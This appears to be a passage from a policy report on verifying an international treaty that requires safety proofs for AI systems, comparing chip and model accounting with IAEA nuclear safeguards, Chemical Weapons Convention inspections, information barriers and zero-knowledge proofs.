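The treaty could also exempt weights that are already public and require a certificate before anyone publishes new ones. B could easily check for violations, since it can visit the same download sites as everyone else. But no certificate could be valid for every user of such a model, so in practice the rule would ban new open-weight models above the treaty's threshold. The rule would also have to bind nearly every country with a capable laboratory, because one publisher outside the treaty could supply the whole world, including the citizens of states that had signed.

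### Compared with a limit on computing power

A proof requirement that covers every copy of a model is harder to police than a limit on computing power. Under a limit on training, a cheat who uses fewer chips needs more time. MIRI's draft allows 10²⁴ operations, which 16 chips would take about 100 weeks to reach. If B had a 30% chance of discovering the chips each year, it would have an even chance of finding them before then. Under a proof requirement, a state can start a forbidden system on one chip within minutes, so keeping the project small doesn't slow it down.

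Limits on computing power lose their advantage over a proof requirement as the limits fall. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that some would already monitor or license small groups of chips. One starts at 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 100 H100 chips, and MIRI's draft starts at 16 chips. Both are far below the 10,000 chips at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of such a treaty to fail, while monitoring known chips and tracking new ones hold up better. Algorithmic progress pushes the limits down, so a treaty based on computing power would gradually run into the same difficulty finding hidden systems that a proof requirement has from the start.

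Systems that control listed installations are easier to find because a power grid or chemical plant has a known address. B's inspectors may need years to visit every plant on the list, but they don't have to search the country for them. Systems on mobile devices are harder to find. A drone, for example, carries its own computer, moves around and belongs to an organisation that keeps secrets. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

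A drafter who wanted a clause that states could police might therefore require proofs only for systems that control a listed fixed installation or run on thousands of chips, roughly the scale that Baker's team studied, and leave the rest to national law. The clause would have to add up all the copies of a model that one state or company runs. Otherwise, an operator could split a large uncertified deployment into many small ones, each below the threshold.

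## Nuclear safeguards as a template

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute came into force in 1957, routinely counts declared items, checks a sample of them and looks for hidden ones. Article II of the statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the Agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. Safeguards are the measures it uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Some of them would work almost unchanged under a proof requirement, but others depend on the fact that uranium and plutonium, unlike software, cannot be copied.

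### Declarations, balances and seals

Under the usual IAEA agreement, as described in the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The state may withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but it has to tell the IAEA and agree with it on arrangements for the period of withdrawal. A government that wanted to keep its military AI outside a proof requirement could cite this as a precedent.

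The state gives the Agency the design of each nuclear plant, which they divide into areas where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. From time to time the operator measures all the material in an area and closes the balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

Suppose a storage facility starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should now hold 110 kg. If the operator finds 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for.

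The seriousness of an inventory discrepancy depends on the form of the material. An operator can count fuel assemblies one by one, so any discrepancy calls for an investigation. Nobody can measure powders, liquids and gases exactly. The IAEA expects a typical error of 0.2% in an enrichment plant, 1% in a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel and 25% in a separate waste store. At 1%, a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium between two inventories has a typical error of 8 kg, the amount the Agency treats as enough for a bomb. If inspectors set their alarm so that measurement error alone triggers it in 1% of balances, they would detect a theft of 8 kg about 9% of the time.

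Seals and cameras help where measurement is weak or impractical. Some reactors, for example, run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors can't count the fuel while the core is closed. In a year without refuelling, they rely on the seal they applied after the last count, then check the fuel when the operator next opens the core.

Inspectors also compare the operator's books with the state's reports and measure a selection of items themselves. They look for dummy fuel assemblies and for material that one plant has borrowed from another for the inspection, which they can counter by visiting both plants at once. At some fuel factories, the operator sends regular records to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore has to commit to its records before knowing whether anyone will check them. The proposal for state B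 to re-run a sample of state A's AI answers uses the same principle.

### Significant quantities and conversion times

The Agency concentrates on significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components.

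| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested every facility it needs and has made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that, under those assumptions, the Agency should detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time. The Agency may accept a longer detection time where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, presumably because such a state would first have to build a secret plant.

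The Agency's standard inspection criteria set a quantity goal and a timeliness goal. To meet the quantity goal, inspectors should be able to conclude at the end of each accounting period that nobody has taken a significant quantity, even a little at a time. To meet the timeliness goal, they should be able to conclude during the year that nobody has taken that much all at once, which requires extra checks between inventories. For plutonium metal, an annual inventory would come months too late, and even a monthly count could come three weeks after a state had finished the weapon components.

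### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants a significant quantity has to empty at least four. If inspectors open n of the N containers at random, each empty one escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all r empty ones escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ʳ. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, gives the sampling rule:

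n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

The IAEA rounds the result up. With N = 200, r = 4 and a 10% chance of missing all four (β = 0.1), inspectors must open 88 containers.

Suppose A has declared 10,000 servers. If 100 of them are running uncertified software, B wants no more than a 5% chance of missing it. The rule gives 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^0.01), or 295.1, so B checks 296 servers, fewer than 3%. The sample hardly grows with the size of the site if the share of misused servers stays the same. For 1,000 misused servers out of 100,000, it is 300. B's 95% chance of detection is higher than the 20%, 50% or 90% that the IAEA commonly uses to plan its samples. At 90%, B would need 228 checks.

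Sampling works much less well when r is small:

| Misused servers out of 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 296 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

A proof requirement forbids even one uncertified copy, so B would have to check nearly everything to verify compliance. The parties could instead agree on a threshold, such as 100 servers running uncertified copies, and accept that B's sampling would often miss smaller violations. The IAEA makes a similar choice with plutonium, for which it sets a "significant quantity" of 8 kg. That figure is a physical estimate of how much a bomb takes, whereas a server threshold would be a political compromise about how much harm the servers could do.

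The rule also assumes that checking a misused server always reveals the misuse. If a check reveals it only half the time, B needs about 590 checks.

Timing is a greater problem, because A can stop an uncertified model in seconds when inspectors reach the gate, whereas an emptied container stays empty until somebody refills it. B would do better to sample A's records of past work. If B re-runs 300 randomly chosen answers a day and 1% of the answers came from an uncertified model, B has a 95% chance of catching at least one that day. Over 30 days, the same daily sampling gives a 95% chance of catching cheating that affects one answer in 3,000.

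### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Even a good sample comes from a list that the inspected state has supplied. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha. Routine inspections had covered only agreed points in declared facilities. The Agency could ask for a special inspection if a state's information seemed inadequate, but Iraq's accounts for its declared material gave it little reason to ask.

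Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) find that the most significant changes to safeguards came after 1991 and altered both the philosophy of verification and the inspectors' work. In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2 to check that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. It could introduce some of the new measures under its existing powers, but the rest required states' consent, which it sought through the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

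A state that accepts the protocol tells the Agency much more, and the nuclear items have rough counterparts in AI:

- Uranium mines and ore plants show where material enters the system, as chip factories do for computing power.
- Descriptions of all the buildings on a nuclear site would have covered the neighbours of the declared buildings at Tuwaitha. An AI treaty could ask for the same at a data centre.
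- Reports on the manufacture and export of specialised equipment correspond to reports on high-bandwidth memory and chip-making machines.
- Reports on research into the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present, correspond to reports on AI training methods.

The protocol also gives inspectors access to places that routine inspections leave out. The Agency combines their findings with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and tips from other governments, and evaluates the state as a whole. If it finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities.

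The Agency first drew the broader conclusion for a state in 1999. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force in 2024, 25 years later, and 137 of them also had Additional Protocols. The Agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, about 41% of those with comprehensive agreements. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

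States that had joined on the original terms did not have to accept the stronger ones, and 45 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. Drafters of a proof requirement would do better to give the original treaty the power to look for undeclared systems than to hope to add it after a scandal.

One of the best nuclear tools has no obvious AI counterpart. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, and a laboratory analyses individual particles on the cloth that are about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant declared to make only low-enriched fuel would expose past activity, even if the operator had since removed the material. Running an AI model leaves no such particles, and the evidence that it ran consists mainly of logs, which its owner can delete or falsify unless B already holds fingerprints of them.

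### What an AI treaty would count

Chips are the most promising thing to count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that frontier AI needs computing power and that governments could control the movement of the hardware, its design or both. Harack and colleagues add that chips are easier to control verifiably than the data and algorithms that also go into AI, because they are physical objects.

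*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools and works out what a declaration might contain. Where a nuclear site submits an itemised list of its nuclear material, a data centre would submit a confidential list of its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. Chips, like fuel assemblies, are discrete objects with serial numbers, so a missing one should show up as a non-zero balance.

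B can also balance the accounts for chip time. In the imaginary month at A's data centre, B could not account for 1.4% of it, which is not much worse than the 1% error that the IAEA expects when a plant separates plutonium. But the missing 1.4% could be enough to run many uncertified copies of a model, so much smaller amounts matter too.

The computing power needed for a given AI capability also shrinks over time, whereas physics limits how far better bomb designs can reduce the plutonium a bomb needs. If a significant quantity of plutonium shrank at the rate estimated for computing power, it would go from 8 kg to about 300 grams in three years. An AI inspectorate would need the authority to revise its thresholds every few months, and states that had just adjusted their data centres to the old threshold would resist.

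Certificates are easy to count, but they are the equivalent of a nuclear operator's accounting records. A hundred valid certificates in a register show that a hundred systems have accepted proofs, but not what is actually running.

### Whether anyone can account for a copied model

A material balance works because matter doesn't appear from nowhere. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store holds 8 kg less. Reactors create plutonium, but the accounts include an entry for it, and inspectors can estimate the amount from the energy the reactor has produced.

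If A's engineers copy the weights of the uncertified model N onto one disk or a thousand, the original file is still there, so nothing is missing from the balance. Disposal is equally hard to check. The IAEA ends safeguards on material once it has been consumed or diluted beyond use, but A could never show that it had deleted its last copy of N, because B would have to rule out every disk in the country.

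Harack and colleagues consider ways to tie an encrypted model to particular devices. If this worked, a stolen file would be useless on any other chip, and counting the paired chips would amount to counting the usable copies. Pairing would protect a model against thieves and foreign spies, but would do much less against A itself, which trained the model and could have kept an unencrypted copy from before the pairing.

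Monitoring everything that leaves a data centre works better for models trained after the monitoring starts, because it comes too late for models that already existed or that anyone can download.

A treaty could account for the software that runs on declared chips, but not for the models a state possesses. Nuclear safeguards track possession of nuclear material because a state with enough plutonium metal has most of what it needs for a bomb. Similarly, a state with an unverified model stored on a disk has most of what it needs to violate a proof requirement, and other states have no way to find the disk.

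### What replaces conversion time

Suppose B makes the same worst-case assumptions about A that the Agency makes about a state with plutonium. B then assumes that A already has N, has tested it and has chips to spare. The conversion time is the few minutes it takes to load the model, and no schedule of visits would let inspectors detect a violation that quickly.

Nuclear states can reduce this kind of problem by keeping their material in forms that take longer to convert. Uranium enriched to less than 20% takes 3 to 12 months to turn into weapon components, while highly enriched uranium metal takes days. Slow links between groups of chips would similarly delay AI training, but they would not delay the use of a finished model.

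The IAEA's safeguards agreements allow continuous inspection at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, where less frequent inspection would not be enough. At declared AI sites, the equivalents would be network taps, power sensors and regular attestation.

It may make more sense to measure the time from the start of the violation to the harm. The IAEA already plans its work by analysing acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain a significant quantity. In one of its examples, a state diverts spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden one. Inspectors can stop the state by detecting any step in time.

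For AI, how quickly harm could follow depends on what A wants program N to do. If A uses N to help design a weapon, the work may take months, and B could still act on a discovery made after a week. If A connects N to a power grid and N makes a mistake, the harm could follow within seconds, too fast for any inspection to prevent it. A mechanism at the plant, such as a chip that refuses to start unapproved software, therefore has to block the program beforehand. Inspectors would then check that nobody had tampered with the mechanism, which is less urgent and more familiar work.

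### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. He repeated his call for one at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026 (Kalak, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*, 2026). In May 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), OpenAI expressed support for a global governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) includes such an agency among four institutions. The others are national regulation, a non-proliferation treaty for AI and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

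The proposals differ in what the agency would do. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, finds that they would generally have it set and monitor safety standards and share the benefits of AI around the world. Some would also have it monitor advanced chips. Wasil adds a less discussed function, modelled on the IAEA's emergency centre, which shares information and helps countries request assistance during a nuclear accident. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, describes an agency that would use access to part of the computing supply chain to know where the largest data centres are, much as the IAEA tracks enriched uranium. None of these versions requires formal proof before a system can run, though an agency that set safety standards could add that requirement.

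Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI, and Ian Stewart doubts that the IAEA is the best model for regulating it. Krawec lists the usual reasons for rejecting the comparison with nuclear safeguards as differences in the technology, in enforceability and in the role of states. The difference in technology is a strong objection to tracking models, because models can be copied, but a much weaker one to counting chips. The role of states seems an even weaker objection. Companies run many of the world's nuclear power stations, and the safeguards agreement binds the government that licenses them. A government could take on the same responsibility for its AI companies.

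The objection about enforcement is correct, but it applies to nuclear material as well. Wasil stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anyone, so the response to a breach depends on governments, especially the great powers. Brundage concludes from Iran's case that an IAEA for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises. In November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but that full inspections had not resumed. Wasil also notes that the IAEA's founders could build on a consensus about the danger after the use of atomic weapons in the Second World War, whereas experts still disagree about whether and how AI might cause a catastrophe.

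The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most for AI, have less experience of being inspected than most states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for them and the other three recognised nuclear-weapon states covered only selected facilities under voluntary agreements. A comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol allows inspectors to look for undeclared material across a state's whole territory, and neither government has had to accept this.

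Krawec proposes borrowing individual tools before anyone creates an agency. The IAEA runs a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and other public material twice a day, and its analysts confirm or discard each entry. Krawec judges an AI version highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without any government's consent. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium and that of the hardware inventory as low, because the inventory needs a central body with the power to demand it. The easiest tools are the least informative for a proof requirement. A database of public announcements would help B spot a new data centre but would hardly ever reveal which program runs inside it.

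### The scale of the work

In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That is an average of two to three per location, though the effort varies with what each one holds. The IAEA's head of safeguards expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power. Some years earlier, the agency had warned that funding for safeguards was not keeping pace with demand.

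A proof requirement for listed industrial plants would be a larger undertaking than nuclear safeguards, because a single country with 5,000 such plants would have nearly four times as many sites as the Agency visits worldwide. Nuclear inspectors can also concentrate on sites that hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas a small controller in an ordinary chemical works could be as dangerous as one in a large refinery. An agency that covered only sites with thousands of AI chips would have far fewer places to visit, but it would need permanent equipment and staff at many of them, because a state can change what its chips are running at any time.

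## Inspection without disclosure: lessons from chemical weapons and warhead checks

To convince state B that it runs only certified systems, state A has to show B evidence, and almost any convincing evidence would also interest B's intelligence services. The most direct way for B to check a model's fingerprint is to copy the weights, which would give B the model itself. A's source code could shorten B's own research, and A's recent computing records might reveal which ministry used the chips and for what. Even a safety certificate can reveal a lot through its world model.

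Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Stolen model weights can be used the same day, whereas building a warhead from stolen drawings still takes years of engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore uses "confidentiality" to mean protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft.

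An inspectorate that collects secrets also becomes a target for hackers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) holds confidential data about chemical companies. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), its staff blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in about five months, and a more advanced attack could expose confidential information if it succeeded. An agency that held the world models of several countries' power grids would be at least as attractive to hackers. It would be safer for its inspectors to learn whether A complies without ever holding the evidence.

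### Inspectors in private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary products. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which the parties can amend.

Each government collects information from its companies and declares it to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain declared its 2024 activities in March 2025, and in August 2025 it declared what it expected its Schedule 1 facilities, which handle the most dangerous chemicals, to do in 2026. An AI treaty could require both kinds of declaration. If A had to declare in advance what its chips would run, B could compare that forecast with the later account.

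In a routine inspection, a team visits a declared site and checks that the declaration is true. The American Chemical Society's *CW Inspections* describes these visits as cooperative. By June 2014 the OPCW had inspected over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. In 2025 it carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals and whose equipment might also be suitable for making more dangerous ones. The equivalent for AI would be a visit to a data centre that runs no covered system but could.

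If there are still about 5,000 sites, visiting them all at a rate of 200 a year would take 25 years. Ordinary plants probably wait even longer, since the most dangerous facilities need more frequent visits. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its Director-General warned in March that rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

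Money has since become the bigger problem. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that in November the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget and would pause operational activities in December. By October the United States, its largest contributor, had reportedly paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on the United States and China for money and access, so either could weaken inspections of its own data centres by paying late. Drafters could require several years' contributions in advance.

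Companies accept inspections partly because the Convention protects their secrets. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the annex on confidential information has the same legal status as the articles. The duty to protect a company's confidential information is therefore as binding as the duty to admit inspectors.

### Challenge inspection and managed access

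A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, made at the request of another party. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) obliges the accused state to permit it. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of all its members, which is 31 of 41 votes. The inspection therefore goes ahead unless the accused state can gather enough votes to stop it, whereas most international bodies require the accuser to gather votes for action.

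The timetable for an undeclared site appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

- At least 12 hours before the team lands, the host learns which site it will inspect.
- Within 12 hours of the landing, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave.
- Within 36 hours, the host takes the team to the edge of the site.
- If they disagree about where that edge is, they negotiate for up to 72 hours more, after which the host's proposed perimeter applies. It must enclose the whole area that the accuser named.
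- No later than 108 hours after landing, the team gets access within the perimeter.

At a declared factory, the host must bring the inspection team to the perimeter within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, rules that let them see what they need while the host shields unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and let the team choose a set number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it withholds is not part of a violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to hide a violation. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, including any obstruction.

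The rule on samples is the most useful one for AI. Laboratory analysis of a factory sample could reveal trade secrets, so the host may limit it to checking whether a listed chemical, or something it breaks down into, is present. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly compare the fingerprints of running programs with the list of certified ones and learn only whether any fingerprint was missing from the list.

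The rest of the procedure would need to be redesigned. Suppose B suspects that A is running the uncertified model N in an army data centre. Inspectors might not get in until five days after A learns which site they want to see, and A could delete N in seconds. The Convention also exempts people leaving the site from inspection, so an officer could carry N out on a disk. Logging off the computers is a sensible precaution in a chemical factory, but in a data centre it would hide most of what the inspectors had come to see.

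Hardware is harder to hide, but a prepared crew might load the servers for 5,000 chips onto a few lorries in the 24 hours before the host has to start recording traffic. Eight-chip servers weigh roughly 130 kg each, so the full load would be about 80 tonnes. The power supply and cooling would remain, and A would have to explain them. An AI version of the procedure would therefore need to start monitoring the exits, including the network cables, almost as soon as A got the notice. At declared sites, fingerprints that B's devices had already recorded would matter more than anything the inspectors saw on arrival.

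### A right that nobody has used

By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, no state had requested a challenge inspection or the Convention's formal investigation of alleged use, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Investigators had instead gone to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, among other countries, under ad hoc arrangements.

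In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. In March 2026, France and other parties took a milder step over the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, jointly requesting clarification, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Article IX requires the recipient of such a request to answer within ten days. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that in late November the OPCW's head was still disappointed at the lack of sufficiently detailed information. Sudan's authorities deny the allegations, and the OPCW's staff have no authority to open an inquiry there on their own initiative.

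The right to demand an inspection might deter cheating even if nobody uses it, and the violations it deterred would not show up in the statistics. Deterrence does not explain the Sudan case well, because the allegations were public and serious and states still did not request an inspection. Accusers have good reasons to hold back. The request has to include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent, and it may demand an inspection of its accuser in return.

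Disuse also lets practical arrangements lapse. The OPCW keeps training inspectors, but as of May 2025, 51 parties had not named an airport or other entry point for them, and 107 had not provided radio frequencies for them to use.

A proof requirement would be safer if the inspectorate itself chose some sites at random for short-notice visits, so that a visit would not imply an accusation. These visits would also give everyone practice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an initial, incomplete system for AI, with powers and precedents that let states close its gaps quickly when the political will appears. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes such a power but has no precedent for using it.

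### Information barriers

The secrecy problem is sharpest for nuclear weapons. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the object in the container is a real warhead. Radiation measurements could tell them, but would also reveal details of the design, which the host wants to keep from its rivals and, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, must not pass to states without nuclear weapons.

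An information barrier is a device that makes the full measurement but shows only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. Their box combined a gamma-ray detector with simple electronics. It checked whether an object contained plutonium with the isotopes typical of weapons and lit a green or a red lamp. In exercises in 2008 and 2009, the two countries reversed their real roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and the British playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. They used a substitute radioactive source in place of a warhead.

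The host fears that such a box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to light the green lamp. Britain and Norway therefore designed the equipment jointly. The usual additional safeguard is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors pick at random which one to use and which to take apart. If the host has rigged one box out of ten, the inspectors have only a 10% chance of using it, and if it has rigged them all, the first one they open will reveal the tampering. The inspectors have to open the boxes before the measurement, because a host is unlikely to hand over a box that has measured a real warhead.

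The same approach would suit the sealed room where A's and B's computers repeat a sample of A's work and release only a verdict. Shih and colleagues discuss how the United States and China might develop checking methods that both countries trust. A joint project on the scale of the British and Norwegian one would be a modest start.

Pass-or-fail answers can still leak information if the inspector may choose the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An inspector allowed to ask whether the first weight is above zero, then whether it is above a half, and so on, could eventually learn all of the model's weights. The parties have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them.

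### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

A lump of suitable plutonium would pass an attribute check like the British and Norwegian one, even though it isn't a warhead. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to test whether a warhead is identical to one that inspectors already accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

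The host shines neutrons through the object onto an array of detectors. Before the test, it secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead would let 1,800 neutrons reach one detector, the host preloads 3,200, for a total of 5,000. A genuine warhead therefore produces a uniform picture, with about 5,000 at every detector, and the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. If a dummy lets 2,300 neutrons through to that same detector, the total is 5,500. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is typically about 71, so an excess of 500 stands out.

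The variation itself could reveal the design, because a count of 1,800 fluctuates less than a count of 5,000. The host therefore randomizes the preloaded number so that the total fluctuates like a count of 5,000, whatever share came through the warhead.

The host could also cheat by preloading one set of detectors to suit the dummy. To guard against this, the inspectors decide at random which set goes with the dummy and which with the genuine warhead. If the host has cheated, there is a one in two chance that the sets are swapped and both pictures are wrong. After five repetitions, the host's chance of escaping detection is one in 32. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the principle with patterns of metal cubes in place of warheads.

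Software is easier to compare than warheads because matching digital fingerprints can show that two files are identical without revealing either. A proof requirement also involves showing that the fingerprinted file is safe, which is harder.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing why. The warhead test is a physical version of the same idea.

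Suppose A claims to have coloured a large map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. On some maps this is impossible, and on others it is very hard to do. A wants to convince B without giving away the solution:

1. Out of B's sight, A swaps the colours around at random, perhaps turning everything red into blue and everything blue into green, and covers each country with a card.
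2. B picks any border.
3. A lifts the two cards beside it, and the colours must differ.
4. A covers the map, swaps the colours again, and B picks another border.

In every round B sees two different colours chosen at random. B could have picked such a pair without A's help, so B learns nothing about A's colouring, however many rounds they play. But if the map has 100 borders and A's colouring fails at even one of them, each round has at least a 1% chance of exposing the fault. After 1,375 rounds, A's chance of escaping detection is less than one in a million.

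In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that this method works for far more than maps. Any statement whose proof a computer can check quickly can be turned into a map that has a valid three-colouring only if the statement is true. One such statement is that a proof checker accepts a certain formal proof. Modern systems use more efficient mathematics and replace B's choices with numbers computed from A's own sealed data, so A can produce a single file that anyone can check later.

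A safety certificate would then have an open part and a hidden part. A would publish the specification, the world model and a fingerprint of its program, computed with some random data mixed in so that B could not test guesses about the program. A would keep the program and the formal proof secret. The zero-knowledge proof would show that A knows both a program with this fingerprint and a formal proof, accepted by the agreed checker, that the program meets the specification in the world model. Attestation or re-running would still have to show that the fingerprinted program is the one in use.

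Some of the cryptography for inspection without disclosure already exists. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh described zkPi, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that someone holds a valid proof in the proof language Lean, without revealing that proof. One use they suggested was showing that a secret program is safe when its safety proof might reveal the code.

### What zero-knowledge proofs of AI cost

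Hiding a certificate takes a one-time computation that grows with the length of the formal proof and the size of the program. Given four and a half minutes per theorem, zkPi handled more than half of the theorems in one Lean library and about a seventh of those in a larger, more advanced one. Safety proofs are much longer than the proofs of typical theorems. The original proof of the operating-system kernel seL4, for example, ran to about 200,000 lines. The method looks reasonable for a small reactor controller but not for a general-purpose model, which has no formal safety proof to hide.

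The technique can also show that a secret model produced a particular answer, and here the model's size matters directly. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The model was about a ninth the size of gpt-oss-120B. Work in 2025 concentrated more on speed than size. zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. zkPyTorch's developers reported about 150 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

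At 150 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer takes nearly 21 hours. Proving 300 sampled answers a day would occupy about 260 machines around the clock, and a model 15 times larger would need roughly 15 times as many. Proof systems also work in whole numbers, so developers first have to round the model's weights, and the proof then covers a slightly different model from the one that usually runs. These methods are improving quickly and the 2025 figures may already be too high, but re-running an answer in a sealed room takes seconds.

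For that reason, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tentatively ranks offline, sealed rooms first and zero-knowledge proofs second, "if and when they mature". Zero-knowledge proofs could matter most where A would never let B put a computer, because they need only a file, whereas a sealed room needs a building that both sides can guard.

B also has to trust more software. Its engineers can read a 300-line proof checker in an afternoon, but the code for a zero-knowledge system is far longer, and a mistake in it could let A prove something false. Writing its own version would protect B against a bug in A's software, but not against a flaw in the method both versions use.

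### What A still has to show

Cryptography could hide the specification as well, but A's proof would then be worthless to B, because the secret specification might require only that the controller output a number. B has to read the specification to know what A has promised, and the world model to judge whether the promise will hold in reality.

A can sometimes keep a detail secret by proving a more general claim. Suppose the exact capacity of a pump is a trade secret. The published world model could give only a range, from 40 to 60 litres a second, and the proof would have to hold for every value in it. B can judge whether the range is plausible without learning the exact capacity. The proof is harder, though, and the controller may need to be more cautious, since it must be safe with the worst pump in the range.

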